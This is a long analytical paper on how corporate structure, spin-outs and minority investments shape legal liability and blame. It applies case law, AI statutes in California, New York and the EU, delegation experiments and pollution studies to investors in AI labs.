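When a company spins out a risky business with too little money, it may face a claim for fraudulent transfer. Creditors can often win without proving fraud, by showing that the parent meant to keep assets out of their reach, or that it took assets without giving fair value and left the spin-out insolvent or short of capital. They typically have four years to bring the claim, according to *Environmental Spinoffs* by Larcker, Tayan and Baker.

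Their main example is Kerr-McGee, an oil company that spun off its chemicals subsidiary, Tronox, in 2005 and 2006. Tronox also took on the liabilities of chemical businesses that Kerr-McGee had already closed. Tronox's listing documents put its environmental reserves at $239 million, and Kerr-McGee agreed to reimburse at most $100 million beyond that. Potential buyers expected higher costs, and one group had proposed paying $1.2 billion for Tronox without its environmental liabilities but only $300 million with them.

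Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A judge later found that Kerr-McGee had acted with "intent to hinder". Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee for $16 billion three months after the spin-off, paid $5.15 billion to end the case.

Parent companies have good defences, though. They can show that an outside firm judged the spin-out solvent, even if that firm got its figures from company officers, as Tronox alleged happened in its case. Accounting rules also let a company assign no value to a possible liability that it can't reasonably estimate. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, complained that DuPont had assigned no value to claims over a chemical used to make Teflon because they were "so volatile and potentially huge". A judge sent the dispute to private arbitration under the companies' contract.

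The same accounting problem would be worse for an AI spin-out. Nobody can reliably estimate how much harm its future models might cause, so its opening accounts might show no liability for that harm. If it had enough money at the start and released a harmful model five years later, a fraudulent-transfer claim against the former parent would probably fail.

A contract that assigns liabilities to a spin-out protects the parent only as long as the spin-out can pay. In 1997, Monsanto made its chemicals spin-out, Solutia, responsible for old pollution, but an Alabama jury still found against both companies in 2002. After Solutia went bankrupt the next year, Monsanto set aside $600 million for Solutia's problems and later invested another $250 million in it. A lab's promise to cover its investor's legal costs would be equally weak if a disaster bankrupted the lab.

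Fraudulent-transfer law can also apply to money a failing company pays its shareholders. If a start-up distributed the whole fee from a licence-and-hire deal while it knew of serious claims over its product, creditors might try to recover the money from its investors. The hiring company would be safer, provided it had paid a fair price for the licence.

### The legal risk of oversight

These rules can reward an investor for ignoring safety risks. If it studies a lab's test results, sends engineers to run more tests and insists on approving each release, it creates evidence for a claim of direct liability or negligent undertaking. An investor that holds non-voting shares and never asks about safety creates very little such evidence. The active investor also gets no legal credit for blocking a dangerous release, because nobody is hurt or sues, and courts see only the releases it allowed.

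The testing example from the economic models shows how this could change a decision (figures are again in millions of dollars). Suppose the investor owns 49% of a lab worth 500 and would bear half of the 800 in reputational damage. If it stays passive, the lab releases the model untested, and the investor has a 5% chance of losing its stake of 245 and 400 in reputation, an expected loss of about 32.3. The investor therefore steps in and makes the lab run the tests. It pays 19.6 towards them, but the chance of the same loss falls to 1%, so its total expected cost is about 26.1.

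Now suppose that stepping in gives a court grounds to make the investor pay the 1,500 of harm that the lab can't. If the chance that a court does so after a disaster is q, the expected cost of stepping in rises by 0.01 × 1,500 × q = 15q. When q is above about 0.41, the investor does better to stay away, and the lab skips the tests.

But ignoring a known danger can create liability too. Knowledge is part of the test for aiding and abetting, and an investor can't always avoid meeting that part by refusing to look. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court held that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. At least one AI investor has had a right to advance notice of its lab's important decisions, which would make it hard to claim ignorance.

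English courts have gone further. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held a parent liable to a subsidiary's employee who had developed asbestosis. The parent knew that the subsidiary's factory was unsafe, knew more about the danger than the subsidiary did, and should have foreseen that the subsidiary would rely on that knowledge. A technology company that builds its own frontier models and funds a smaller lab might also know more than the lab about some dangers, though a minority investor is further from the lab than a parent is from its subsidiary. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court added that a parent may owe a duty to outsiders if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it doesn't. An investor that advertised its oversight of a lab's safety but neglected that oversight could face a similar argument.

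In the example, let r be the chance that a court makes a passive investor pay the 1,500 after a disaster. The chance of disaster without testing is 0.05, five times the chance with testing, so this liability adds 0.05 × 1,500 × r = 75r to the expected cost of staying passive. Even if an active investor were certain to be held liable (q = 1), the investor would do better to step in once r was above about 0.12. A fairly small risk of liability for passive investors could therefore cancel the reward for staying passive.

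In the United States, r is probably low. People generally have no duty to control another person's conduct unless they have a special relationship with that person or the victim, and owning shares does not usually create one. But q may also be lower than investors fear, because an investor that tests a model with reasonable care is not liable for negligent undertaking. An investor can also encourage caution at less legal risk by making outside testing a general condition of its funding and letting the lab choose the testers and run the release. This arrangement is closer to the general policies that the court in *Bestfoods* treated as normal for an investor.

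### Whom American AI laws bind

Legislators could make investors responsible by statute. The California Legislature came closest with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. One clause would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, so that the state could collect the full amount from any of them. Courts would first have had to find that the companies had designed their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the structure stood in the way of penalties, damages or a court order.

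Proving that purpose would have been hard, since companies usually also have tax, antitrust or fundraising reasons for these structures. A minority investor could also have argued that it was not an affiliate. Still, the clause would have made some companies liable without the proof of domination over the lab that veil piercing normally requires.

SB 1047 would also have regulated many investors as suppliers of computing power. A company that rented out enough of it to train a covered model would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer planned to train one, and be able to shut down the models it ran for that customer. These duties would have applied to a cloud company whether or not it owned shares in the lab. The maximum penalties were modest, at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related ones.

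The state's next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. An analysis for the Legislature called it "much narrower". It applies to the "frontier developer", meaning whoever trained the model or initiated its training with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act has no clause on corporate formalities, though it leaves victims' rights under other laws unchanged.

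SB 53 considers affiliates only when deciding whether a developer is large, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The act defines an affiliate as someone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. An investor without votes seems unlikely to qualify, but the act does not define control.

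This definition can favour keeping investor and lab separate. A lab with $100 million in revenue would count as large and owe the heavier duties if a technology giant owned it, but would probably be exempt if the giant were only a non-voting minority investor. Even when an investor's revenue does count, the duties and penalties still fall on the lab.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026). Its revenue test also includes affiliates (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, but victims cannot sue under the act.

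New York does require disclosure of some investors. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a privately held large developer must give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, would therefore be on the list while OpenAI is private, but could drop off once OpenAI's shares trade publicly. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused a disaster, so a lab could cite its investor's involvement in its own defence.

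### Federal law and the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act might face federal opposition, because the order calls on the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress can override state laws, and courts can strike them down if they conflict with valid federal law. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where there is such a conflict.

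The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product-liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals, if the developers published enough about how their models work.

If Congress overrode only state AI statutes, little would change for investors, because California's and New York's statutes impose few duties on them. Overriding ordinary injury law as well would matter more, since most of an investor's exposure comes from veil piercing, negligence and product liability.

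### Names and trademarks in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Buying shares in a lab does not make an investor a provider. An investor that sells an assistant under its own brand, running on the lab's model, becomes the provider of the assistant, while the lab remains the provider of the model. A company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, also takes on the provider's duties.

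The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were careful. Manufacturers include companies that have a product made for them or market one under their own name. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models released before then stay under the 1985 directive unless a later substantial change makes them new products.

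Under the directive, the makers of defective components can also be liable, and components include software or a digital service that the product needs to work. An investor's cloud service could count as a component, depending on how closely it is built into the product. Companies cannot contract out of liability to victims, but the directive covers only some kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not make shareholders liable for owning shares.

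### Which routes are open

A cap on profits has no effect on what an investor owes victims. That liability depends on how much control the investor has and what kind of company it invested in. OpenAI's original capped-profit company was a limited partnership, in which passive partners normally risk only their investment. Under Delaware law, a limited partner that takes part in controlling the business can lose that protection. But it loses it only towards people who dealt with the partnership believing the limited partner was a general partner, which would exclude most accident victims.

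In the table, a licensor is an investor that supplies technology to the lab. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large company receives the licence, so it is a licensor only if it also supplies technology to the start-up.

| Route | Non-voting minority holder | Capped-profit investor | Licensor | Former parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Almost closed | Almost closed, unless it dominates the lab | Closed, unless it also owns and dominates the lab | Almost closed, and only for the time it owned the business |
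| Direct liability | Only if its staff direct releases | Only if its staff direct releases | Only if its staff direct releases | Open for its own acts before the split |
| Negligent undertaking | Only if it takes on safety work | Only if it takes on safety work | Only if it takes on safety work | Open if it keeps doing safety work |
| Aiding and abetting | Needs knowledge and substantial help | Needs knowledge and substantial help | Needs knowledge and substantial help | Needs knowledge and substantial help |
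| Defective component | Closed, unless it is also a supplier | Closed, unless it is also a supplier | Open | Open for technology it still supplies |
| Apparent manufacturer | Only if it sells the product as its own | Only if it sells the product as its own | Open if it lends its brand and helps design or distribute the product | Open if it still sells the product as its own |
| Fraudulent transfer | Only for payouts from a failing lab | Only for payouts from a failing lab | Closed, unless it took the lab's assets too cheaply | Open, typically for four years |
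| California and New York AI acts | Not bound | Not bound | Bound only if it trained a frontier model | Bound only for models it trained |
| EU rules | Bound only as a supplier or under its own brand | Bound only as a supplier or under its own brand | Open for defective components | Open for products it put on the market |

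## Experiments on delegation and blame

If courts rarely hold an investor liable, its main reason to want caution may be fear for its reputation. The risk to its reputation depends on whether people blame someone less for a harm that another party carries out. Psychologists and economists have tested this with invented companies and small sums of money. They have also tested whether people delegate acts they expect to be blamed for in order to reduce the blame.

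### Merck's old drugs

Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, based their first experiment on a real sale. In August 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two old cancer drugs, Mustargen and Cosmegen, to Ovation, a small firm that bought slow-selling medicines from large companies. Fewer than 5,000 patients a year used them. In February 2006 a retired woman in Texas paid $77.50 for two weeks' supply of Mustargen, and two weeks later the refill cost her $548.01. These figures come from a New York Times article by Alex Berenson, reposted by the blogger photobug2185 (2006) in *Are drug companies ripping us off*. The price of Cosmegen rose from $16.79 to $593.75, according to Drug Store News' *Drug companies jack up prices of medications after launch*.

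Ovation told the Times that it needed the money for manufacturing facilities and for research on rare diseases. But Merck was still making both drugs for it. Paharia and colleagues thought Merck had probably foreseen the increases and shared in the profit, through the sale price or the manufacturing contract, though they had no proof.

In the same month, Merck sold Ovation a third drug, Indocin, then the only approved drug for a dangerous heart defect in premature babies. Merck had charged about $26 a vial, and Ovation raised the price by roughly 1,300%. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* on a 2008 Federal Trade Commission case against Ovation, Rosch suggested that Merck had not done this itself because a very high price for a drug given to premature babies could have damaged its reputation and its sales of more profitable drugs. Ovation had no such range of products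 to protect, so the sale removed the constraint. Another commissioner, Leibowitz, also thought that Merck had perhaps kept the price low to avoid such damage.

No court tested that theory, because the FTC's complaint challenged Ovation's later purchase of a competing heart drug, not its deal with Merck. An appeals court ruled against the agency in August 2011, as Rosch (2011) noted in *Separate Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*. Truth on the Market's *No Ovation for FTC's Latest Enforcement Theory* (2008) questioned why a drug's transfer to a new owner should count as monopolization when no competitors had combined. That objection concerns antitrust law, and Merck could have feared for its reputation whether or not the objection is right.

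A better reason for doubt is that large drug companies sometimes raise prices sharply under their own names. Abbott raised the price of its AIDS drug Norvir from $54 to $265 a month in 2003 and refused to reverse the increase when patient groups protested. Merck may simply have paid little attention to products this small.

### How people judge the seller

In the experiment, 150 people recruited online read about a company whose cancer drug cost $2.50 a pill to make and sold for $3. One group read that the company raised the price to $9. The other read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Both groups rated how unethical the original company had been, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.85 when the company raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, even though patients paid more after the sale.

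A third group saw both versions and said which was worse, on a scale from −5 (the company acting itself) to 5 (the sale). They thought the sale was somewhat worse. Paharia and colleagues found the same reversal in two other scenarios, with 165 and 69 people.

| Scenario | Company acts itself | Company sells to another firm | Both seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug | Price rises to $9: 6.85 | Price rises to $15: 5.05 | 0.94 |
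| Housing on toxic land | 40% clean-up: 7.09 | No clean-up: 5.80 | 1.17 |
| Coal plant | 25% more pollution: 6.92 | 75% more pollution: 5.21 | 2.81 |

In all three scenarios, the sale also led to greater harm. People who saw both versions may therefore have been reacting to the greater harm rather than changing their minds about acting through someone else. The next two experiments addressed this by keeping the final price at $9 in every version.

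### What the seller knew

Two of the new versions made the original company's part in the price rise explicit. In one, the company knew before selling the drug that the buyer would charge $9. In the other, it kept the drug and paid another firm to sell it at $9 under that firm's name. In one experiment, 518 people in Kentucky each read one version. In the other experiment, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four versions, and the analysis covered 43 of these participants.

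| What the company did | Each person saw one version | Each person saw all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it, knowing the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another firm to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw only one version judged a company more leniently if it acted through another firm, even when that firm was only following the company's instructions. People who saw all four versions were still somewhat lenient towards a seller that might not have known what the buyer would do, which is reasonable. But they judged a company that knew what the buyer would do, or controlled the other firm, about as harshly as one that raised the price itself.

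The public seldom has that information about AI investors, and the FTC staff's published study left most of it out. News coverage of a bad release also resembles the single-version experiment, because readers see what the lab did but not what the investor would have done under its own name.

People also judged the company more harshly when prompted to suspect its motive. Paharia and colleagues told people that the company knew the buyer would raise the price, and suggested that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad press. Those who read this suggestion before rating the company averaged 5.42, and those who read it afterwards averaged 4.40. A third group, who read that the company had raised the price itself, averaged 6.36. Suggesting the motive first removed about half of the leniency. A journalist could raise a similar suspicion about an AI investor, although the investor could often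 point to a genuine tax or antitrust reason for the deal.

A replication gives some independent support for the general tendency. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated a 2002 study in which people judged harm less severely when it was a by-product of an action, such as jumping out of a bullet's path so that it hits the person behind, as opposed to pulling that person in front as a shield. According to FORRT's *The Preference for Indirect Harm*, which tracks replications, the researchers found the effect among 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, at just under half a standard deviation in both groups. But no second person makes a decision in these scenarios, so the replication doesn't confirm the results about companies.

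### Paying to punish

People may be less forgiving when real money is at stake than when they rate an imaginary company. In Coffman's (2011) *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, 64 people played a game in groups of four. Player A had $10 to share with player C. A could divide the money directly or sell player B the right to divide it. B couldn't refuse and had to recover the price from the $10. Player D saw what happened and could then take away any amount of A's earnings.

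When A kept the full $10, D took away $5.22 on average. When A instead sold the right for $10, which also left C with nothing, D took away only $4.30, so selling left A 92 cents better off. This advantage disappeared when A made $7. D then took away an average of $2.03 if A kept the money directly and $2.02 if A sold.

In one variant, A could allow a third player to take money from C, but this did not clearly change A's punishment ($4.08 without it, $3.67 with it). Using a go-between again reduced punishment in a smaller game with 24 people, in which the go-between took C's money and passed it to A. There, A lost $6.38 after making $10 this way and $7.67 after taking the money directly. Coffman argues that a go-between protects people by distancing them from the outcome.

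Coffman also found that people give less credit for charity when it passes through an intermediary. If the same is true of companies, an investor may get less praise for funding a lab's safety tests than for testing its own model, and so have less reason to fund them.

In Coffman's main game, D could punish only A. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let people punish the go-between as well, which is closer to the AI case because the public can blame the lab. Their subjects were students in Zurich, again in groups of four. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the other two players 1 each. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group. A point was worth three Swiss francs, or about $2.40.

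When A chose the unfair split, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* reports a similar shift in blame even when the go-between has no fair option.

The students in Zurich took advantage of this. When nobody could punish, 17% of those in A's role delegated and 66% chose the unfair split themselves. When punishment was possible, 56% delegated and only 17% chose the unfair split themselves. Delegating also earned A the most, an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

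People who delegated continued to escape most of the punishment when the game was repeated. Another 96 students played it ten times, with new groups each round, and delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. But the groups were anonymous, so nobody could get a reputation for delegating to avoid blame, as a company that kept funding reckless labs might.

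### Whether the outcome gets worse

In the Zurich experiment, shifting blame did not make the results less fair overall. When A could not delegate and others could punish, 63% of groups ended up with the fair split. When A could delegate, 61% did, because the players who received the decision chose the unfair split only about 40% of the time, much like A players who had nobody to delegate to. This is what the main rival account of AI labs would predict, since whoever makes the decision expects the blame and so has a reason to behave well.

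However, those students couldn't choose who would decide for them. In Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's 2010 experiments, people could pick an agent to be selfish on their behalf. According to Bartling and Fischbacher's summary, delegation led to more unfair outcomes. The person delegating felt less responsible, while the agent felt he was only carrying out orders.

The difference matters for AI because investors choose which labs to fund. An investor that picks a cautious lab and leaves it alone may get a release as careful as its own would have been. An investor that picks the lab most willing to launch early, or makes further funding depend on an early launch, is more like the people in Hamman and colleagues' experiments. None of these games involved skipping safety tests, though. They measured selfishness that caused someone else a known loss, whereas a lab that launches early risks causing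 harm.

The Zurich experiments came closest to this in a version where A could leave the choice to a die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. If it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. A was blamed much less for using the die than for choosing the unfair split, but more than for letting another person decide. When the die produced the fair split, A lost only 0.56 points, although the gamble was the same. If the public judges AI companies in this way, an investor that backs a reckless lab will face little criticism until something goes wrong.

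Customers may also be more willing to benefit from harm when another company acts as an intermediary, but the evidence is weaker. Paharia and colleagues asked 743 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to hire a cleaner. A wage above the poverty level would have been about $8 an hour. The average rating was 3.05 among people offered a cleaner directly for $7 an hour and 3.61 among those offered an agency's cleaner for $6.50, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who saw both offers preferred to hire directly.

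### How much blame an investor might keep

In the earlier economic example, an investor with 49% of a lab would want safety tests if the reputational pass-through were above about 31%. The experiments differ widely on how much blame remains after delegation. In Zurich, a player who delegated an unfair choice received 31% of the punishment given to a player who made it directly. The share was 82% in Coffman's game and about 75% in the Kentucky survey, if a rating of 1 in the survey means no blame at all. The Zurich figure is probably lower partly because the students there could punish the person who made the final choice.

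These percentages don't predict how much blame would reach Microsoft or Amazon, because the punishers in Zurich and in Coffman's game knew exactly who had done what and faced a single decision over a few dollars. After a serious AI accident, reporters and lawyers could spend years searching for emails showing what an investor knew. That would probably increase the investor's share of the blame, although much of the public would have stopped following the story by then.

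The experiments also used anonymous players or invented companies, so they could not test whether a scandal spreads from one well-known brand to another with the same owner. Rosch wrote that his theory that Merck worried about such a spread would gain support if investigators found that Merck had persuaded Ovation to keep Indocin's price close to the old one until Ovation could sell the drug in its own packaging. An AI investor whose name appears beside a lab's would have a similar reason to ask for caution, and might lose that reason once its name was removed.

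## Statistical studies of firms shielded from legal liability

Records from factories and banks show how managers behaved when far more was at stake than in a laboratory game. But companies usually choose their own structures. If separately owned plants pollute more, separation may have made their managers careless, or their parent companies may have separated the plants that already polluted most. The most convincing studies therefore use legal changes that the companies did not choose.

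### A ruling that protected some parents more than others

The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay for a subsidiary's toxic waste. Federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, had disagreed about those conditions. In three circuits, a parent was liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary's activities. In four others, it was liable if the subsidiary did not act independently. In the remaining four, the government had to pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests, so parents with plants in the first seven circuits gained protection, while little changed for plants in the other four.

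Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this to make a difference-in-differences comparison. They measured the change in pollution at subsidiaries' plants in the seven circuits and subtracted the change at plants in the other four. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a recession. The method assumes that pollution in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the ruling. Nobody can prove that, but the gap between the groups was fairly flat before 1998 and widened afterwards.

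The data came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which requires plants to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. They covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with about three plants each. The main equation was

log(1 + pounds released into the ground) = βR + plant effect + parent-year effect + chemical-year effect,

where R is 1 for plants in the seven circuits from 1999 onwards and 0 for all others, and β is the effect of the ruling. The plant effect accounts for anything permanently unusual about a plant. The other two effects allow for whatever a parent did at all its plants in a given year, such as a round of cost-cutting, and for national trends in the use of each chemical.

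In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution at the newly protected parents' plants rose by 5% to 9% relative to the comparison group. The rise was about 17% where the parent was publicly traded. Most records show no ground pollution, which makes a percentage change harder to interpret, but the rise was similar (7.5% to 9.6%) among plants that already polluted the ground in 1997.

Several checks support the result. The ruling did not affect plants without a parent company, and those plants did not pollute more in the same seven circuits. Air and water pollution also showed no clear change, as expected, because the clean-up law mainly concerns land. The result held when Akey and Appel left out any one circuit. If a regional boom or a change in local attitudes had caused the increase, at least one of these checks would probably have failed.

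### Less prevention, same production

The plants did less to prevent pollution. Higher production is unlikely to explain the rise in pollution, since neither output nor employment clearly changed. The plants became 15% to 17% less likely to report improvements to their production processes, such as better equipment or tighter control of chemical reactions. The fall was as large as 35% at plants with publicly traded parents. Maintenance schedules, record-keeping and similar operating practices did not change, perhaps because they need less money up front. An AI lab that behaved the same way would cut its most expensive safety tests but keep up its paperwork.

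Limited liability helps a parent only when the subsidiary can't pay its own bills. As Shavell's judgment-proof model predicts, the extra pollution came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores, which measure how promptly a business pays its suppliers. Their pollution rose by about 9%, while subsidiaries with better scores showed no clear increase. Parents close to financial distress also responded about three times as strongly as healthier ones. Akey and Appel urge caution about these results because, within these smaller groups, plants in the seven circuits differed in several ways from plants in the other four.

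The subsidiaries' finances also got worse. Over the whole period, an average of about 4% had a credit score indicating a high risk of late payment, and the ruling raised that share by roughly one percentage point at the affected plants. Parents may have left less money in subsidiaries whose debts they no longer expected to pay. If so, legal protection also weakens caution in a second way, by making the subsidiary more judgment-proof.

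Shareholders seem to have valued the protection. Around the Supreme Court's hearing in March 1998, shares of parent companies with more plants in the seven circuits gained roughly 1% relative to shares of other parents. These shares did not move unusually when the Court announced its decision in June, perhaps because the hearing had already made the outcome fairly clear.

The finance scholar Oren Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, called the work careful but questioned how long the effect would last. Lawmakers can respond to a ruling like this by requiring dangerous businesses to carry insurance, as the US Coast Guard already does for some ships. The data end in 2003, so they would not show any later response.

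### Handing dangerous work to small firms

The plants affected by *Bestfoods* mostly stayed within the same corporate groups. A company can also move dangerous work out of the group. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), the EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32 and never paid.

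In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the US economy between 1967 and 1980, focusing on hazards that cause disease years after workers are exposed. This delay gives a company time to restructure before anyone sues. After companies became strictly liable for such diseases, many small firms entered the industries with the most potential liability. Ringleb and Wiggins took this as a sign that large companies were divesting their most dangerous tasks.

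But a count of small firms can't show who founded them or whether they took over a larger company's work. Some may have entered because safety rules were lighter for them. US workplace regulations, for example, excuse smaller firms from writing formal plans for chemical emergencies. Brooks also found that the large oil companies carried more of their own oil after liability rules tightened, rather than shifting the work to smaller firms. One possible reason for the difference is that an oil spill is immediate and easy to trace, so an oil company could expect to be held liable even if another firm carried the oil. A cancer that appears twenty years later is much harder to connect to a company that once hired the victim's employer.

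Alberini and Austin tested the idea on chemical spills between 1987 and 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up waste sites rose from 27 to 40. The other states required proof of negligence. In the initial estimates, states with strict liability had more than twice as many spill injuries as similar states without it, and about 40% more after adjusting for permanent differences between states.

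States with many serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Once the model accounted for this, strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half.

In states with strict liability, 1% more small plants (fewer than 20 workers) meant 1.24% more injuries, and the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In states with negligence rules, 1% more large plants meant 1.73% more injuries, and the number of small plants made no clear difference. Alberini and Austin concluded that large companies had probably moved risky work to small ones to avoid strict liability, and that the practice was widespread.

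Part of this pattern could arise even if no firm moved any work. Strict liability may have made large firms more careful because they could pay for their spills, while small firms carried on as before. That would explain why larger plants stopped being linked to spills, but not why small plants began to be. The estimate for small plants under negligence rules is too imprecise to settle the question, and the records usually don't identify who caused a spill. Under either explanation, the firms with the least to lose responded least to liability. For AI, the number of workers would be a poor measure of what a firm has to lose, since a lab with few staff can be worth billions.

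### Dirty sites further from the parent

A company can also keep dangerous work in the group but place it in a subsidiary of a subsidiary. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, examined 7,400 sites, from offices to factories, that belonged to the 67 largest chemical groups with US headquarters. They counted the layers of subsidiaries between each site and its parent in 2013, then estimated the chance that an otherwise typical site handled enough toxic chemicals that it had to report to the EPA.

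| Sites compared | Owned directly by the parent | Four layers down |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| Parent based in a strict state | 14.3% | 33.6% |
| Site located in a strict state | 13.9% | 25.1% |
| Site located in a lenient state | 14.7% | 15.7% |

A strict state was one that spent more on the environment per resident and inspected its factories more often. When the parent was based in a lenient state, the chance hardly changed from one layer to the next. Lee and Bansal infer that groups put polluting sites lower down to protect the parent from regulators. Another possible explanation, that groups keep offices near the top and factories below for ease of management, would not explain why the pattern is stronger in strict states.

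The most striking figure in the table, 33.6%, is one of the least certain, because only 64 of the sites were four or more layers down, and 15 of those were polluting sites. It is unclear why the parent's home state should matter so much, since more than four-fifths of the sites were in other states, where the home state's inspectors have no authority. Of the polluting sites, 84% belonged to the parent itself or to a subsidiary one layer below it, although the Strategic Management Society, which publishes the journal, wrote in a summary that the most polluting sites were overwhelmingly distant from their parents.

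Lee and Bansal also followed 1,186 polluting sites from 2010 to 2019. Each extra layer was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. They say they can't show cause. Groups with more layers polluted more in the following years, but groups that polluted more also added layers. A parent that expects trouble at a site may put more layers between itself and the site before the pollution gets worse.

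Lee and Bansal suggest that companies working on AI might protect their main business in the same way, but had no data on this.

### Bankers with their own money at stake

Researchers can study the opposite case in banking, where the law once made some owners and managers pay for losses personally. Until the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. If a bank failed and couldn't repay its depositors, its shareholders lost their investment and could also owe up to the face value of their shares. Shareholders of some banks had triple or unlimited liability.

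The testing example shows what such a rule might do in AI (figures again in millions of dollars). The investor with 49% of a lab worth 500 has a stake of 245. Under double liability it could lose 490 in a disaster, so testing would save it an expected 0.04 × 490 = 19.6, equal to its share of the cost. Triple liability would raise the saving to 29.4, and the investor would want the tests even if it had no reputation to protect. This assumes that the extra liability equals the current value of the stake. The face value of a modern company's shares is often a tiny fraction of their current value, so a copy of the old rule would have almost no effect.

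*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies the personal liability of bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws protected part of a couple's wealth from the husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law changed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

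Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Managers who married after the laws changed were probably younger, and younger bankers may take more risks, but age would not easily explain this pattern.

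These bankers made the risky decisions themselves, so they resemble a lab's executives more than its outside investors. The result suggests that making the people who approve a release personally liable could affect caution even if the investor's liability stayed the same. It also concerns losses large enough to ruin a bank, so it is more relevant to rare disasters than the pollution studies are.

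### From chemical plants to AI labs

The direction of these results is more likely to carry over to AI than their size. *Bestfoods* is the cleanest test because it changed parents' legal liability without changing their ownership or control. But Akey and Appel counted a company as a parent only if it held at least half the voting shares. Such a parent can choose the subsidiary's directors and approve its spending, so it can push the subsidiary to take less care than an independent firm would. An investor with non-voting shares in an AI lab lacks that control, so the effect should be weaker, though pressure through funding or cloud contracts could restore some of the effect.

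Because AI disasters are rare, liability protection could have a smaller or larger effect on AI companies than on chemical companies. Ground pollution builds up every year and stays where inspectors can find it, so a company can plan for the clean-up, which cost an average of $43 million at sites on the government's priority list. AI executives may hardly think about a disaster that has never happened, in which case it matters little who would have to pay for it. If they do take it seriously, the effect could be larger than in the chemical industry, because the harm could exceed a lab's assets by far more.

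Two other differences should make the effect stronger in AI. After *Bestfoods*, separate rules on handling waste still limited how careless chemical plants could be. AI labs face fewer such rules, so their caution depends more on the fear of liability. The ruling also removed only part of the parents' liability, since courts could still pierce the corporate veil or hold a parent liable for running a plant itself. A technology company that takes a minority stake instead of building a model in-house avoids a much larger share of the liability.

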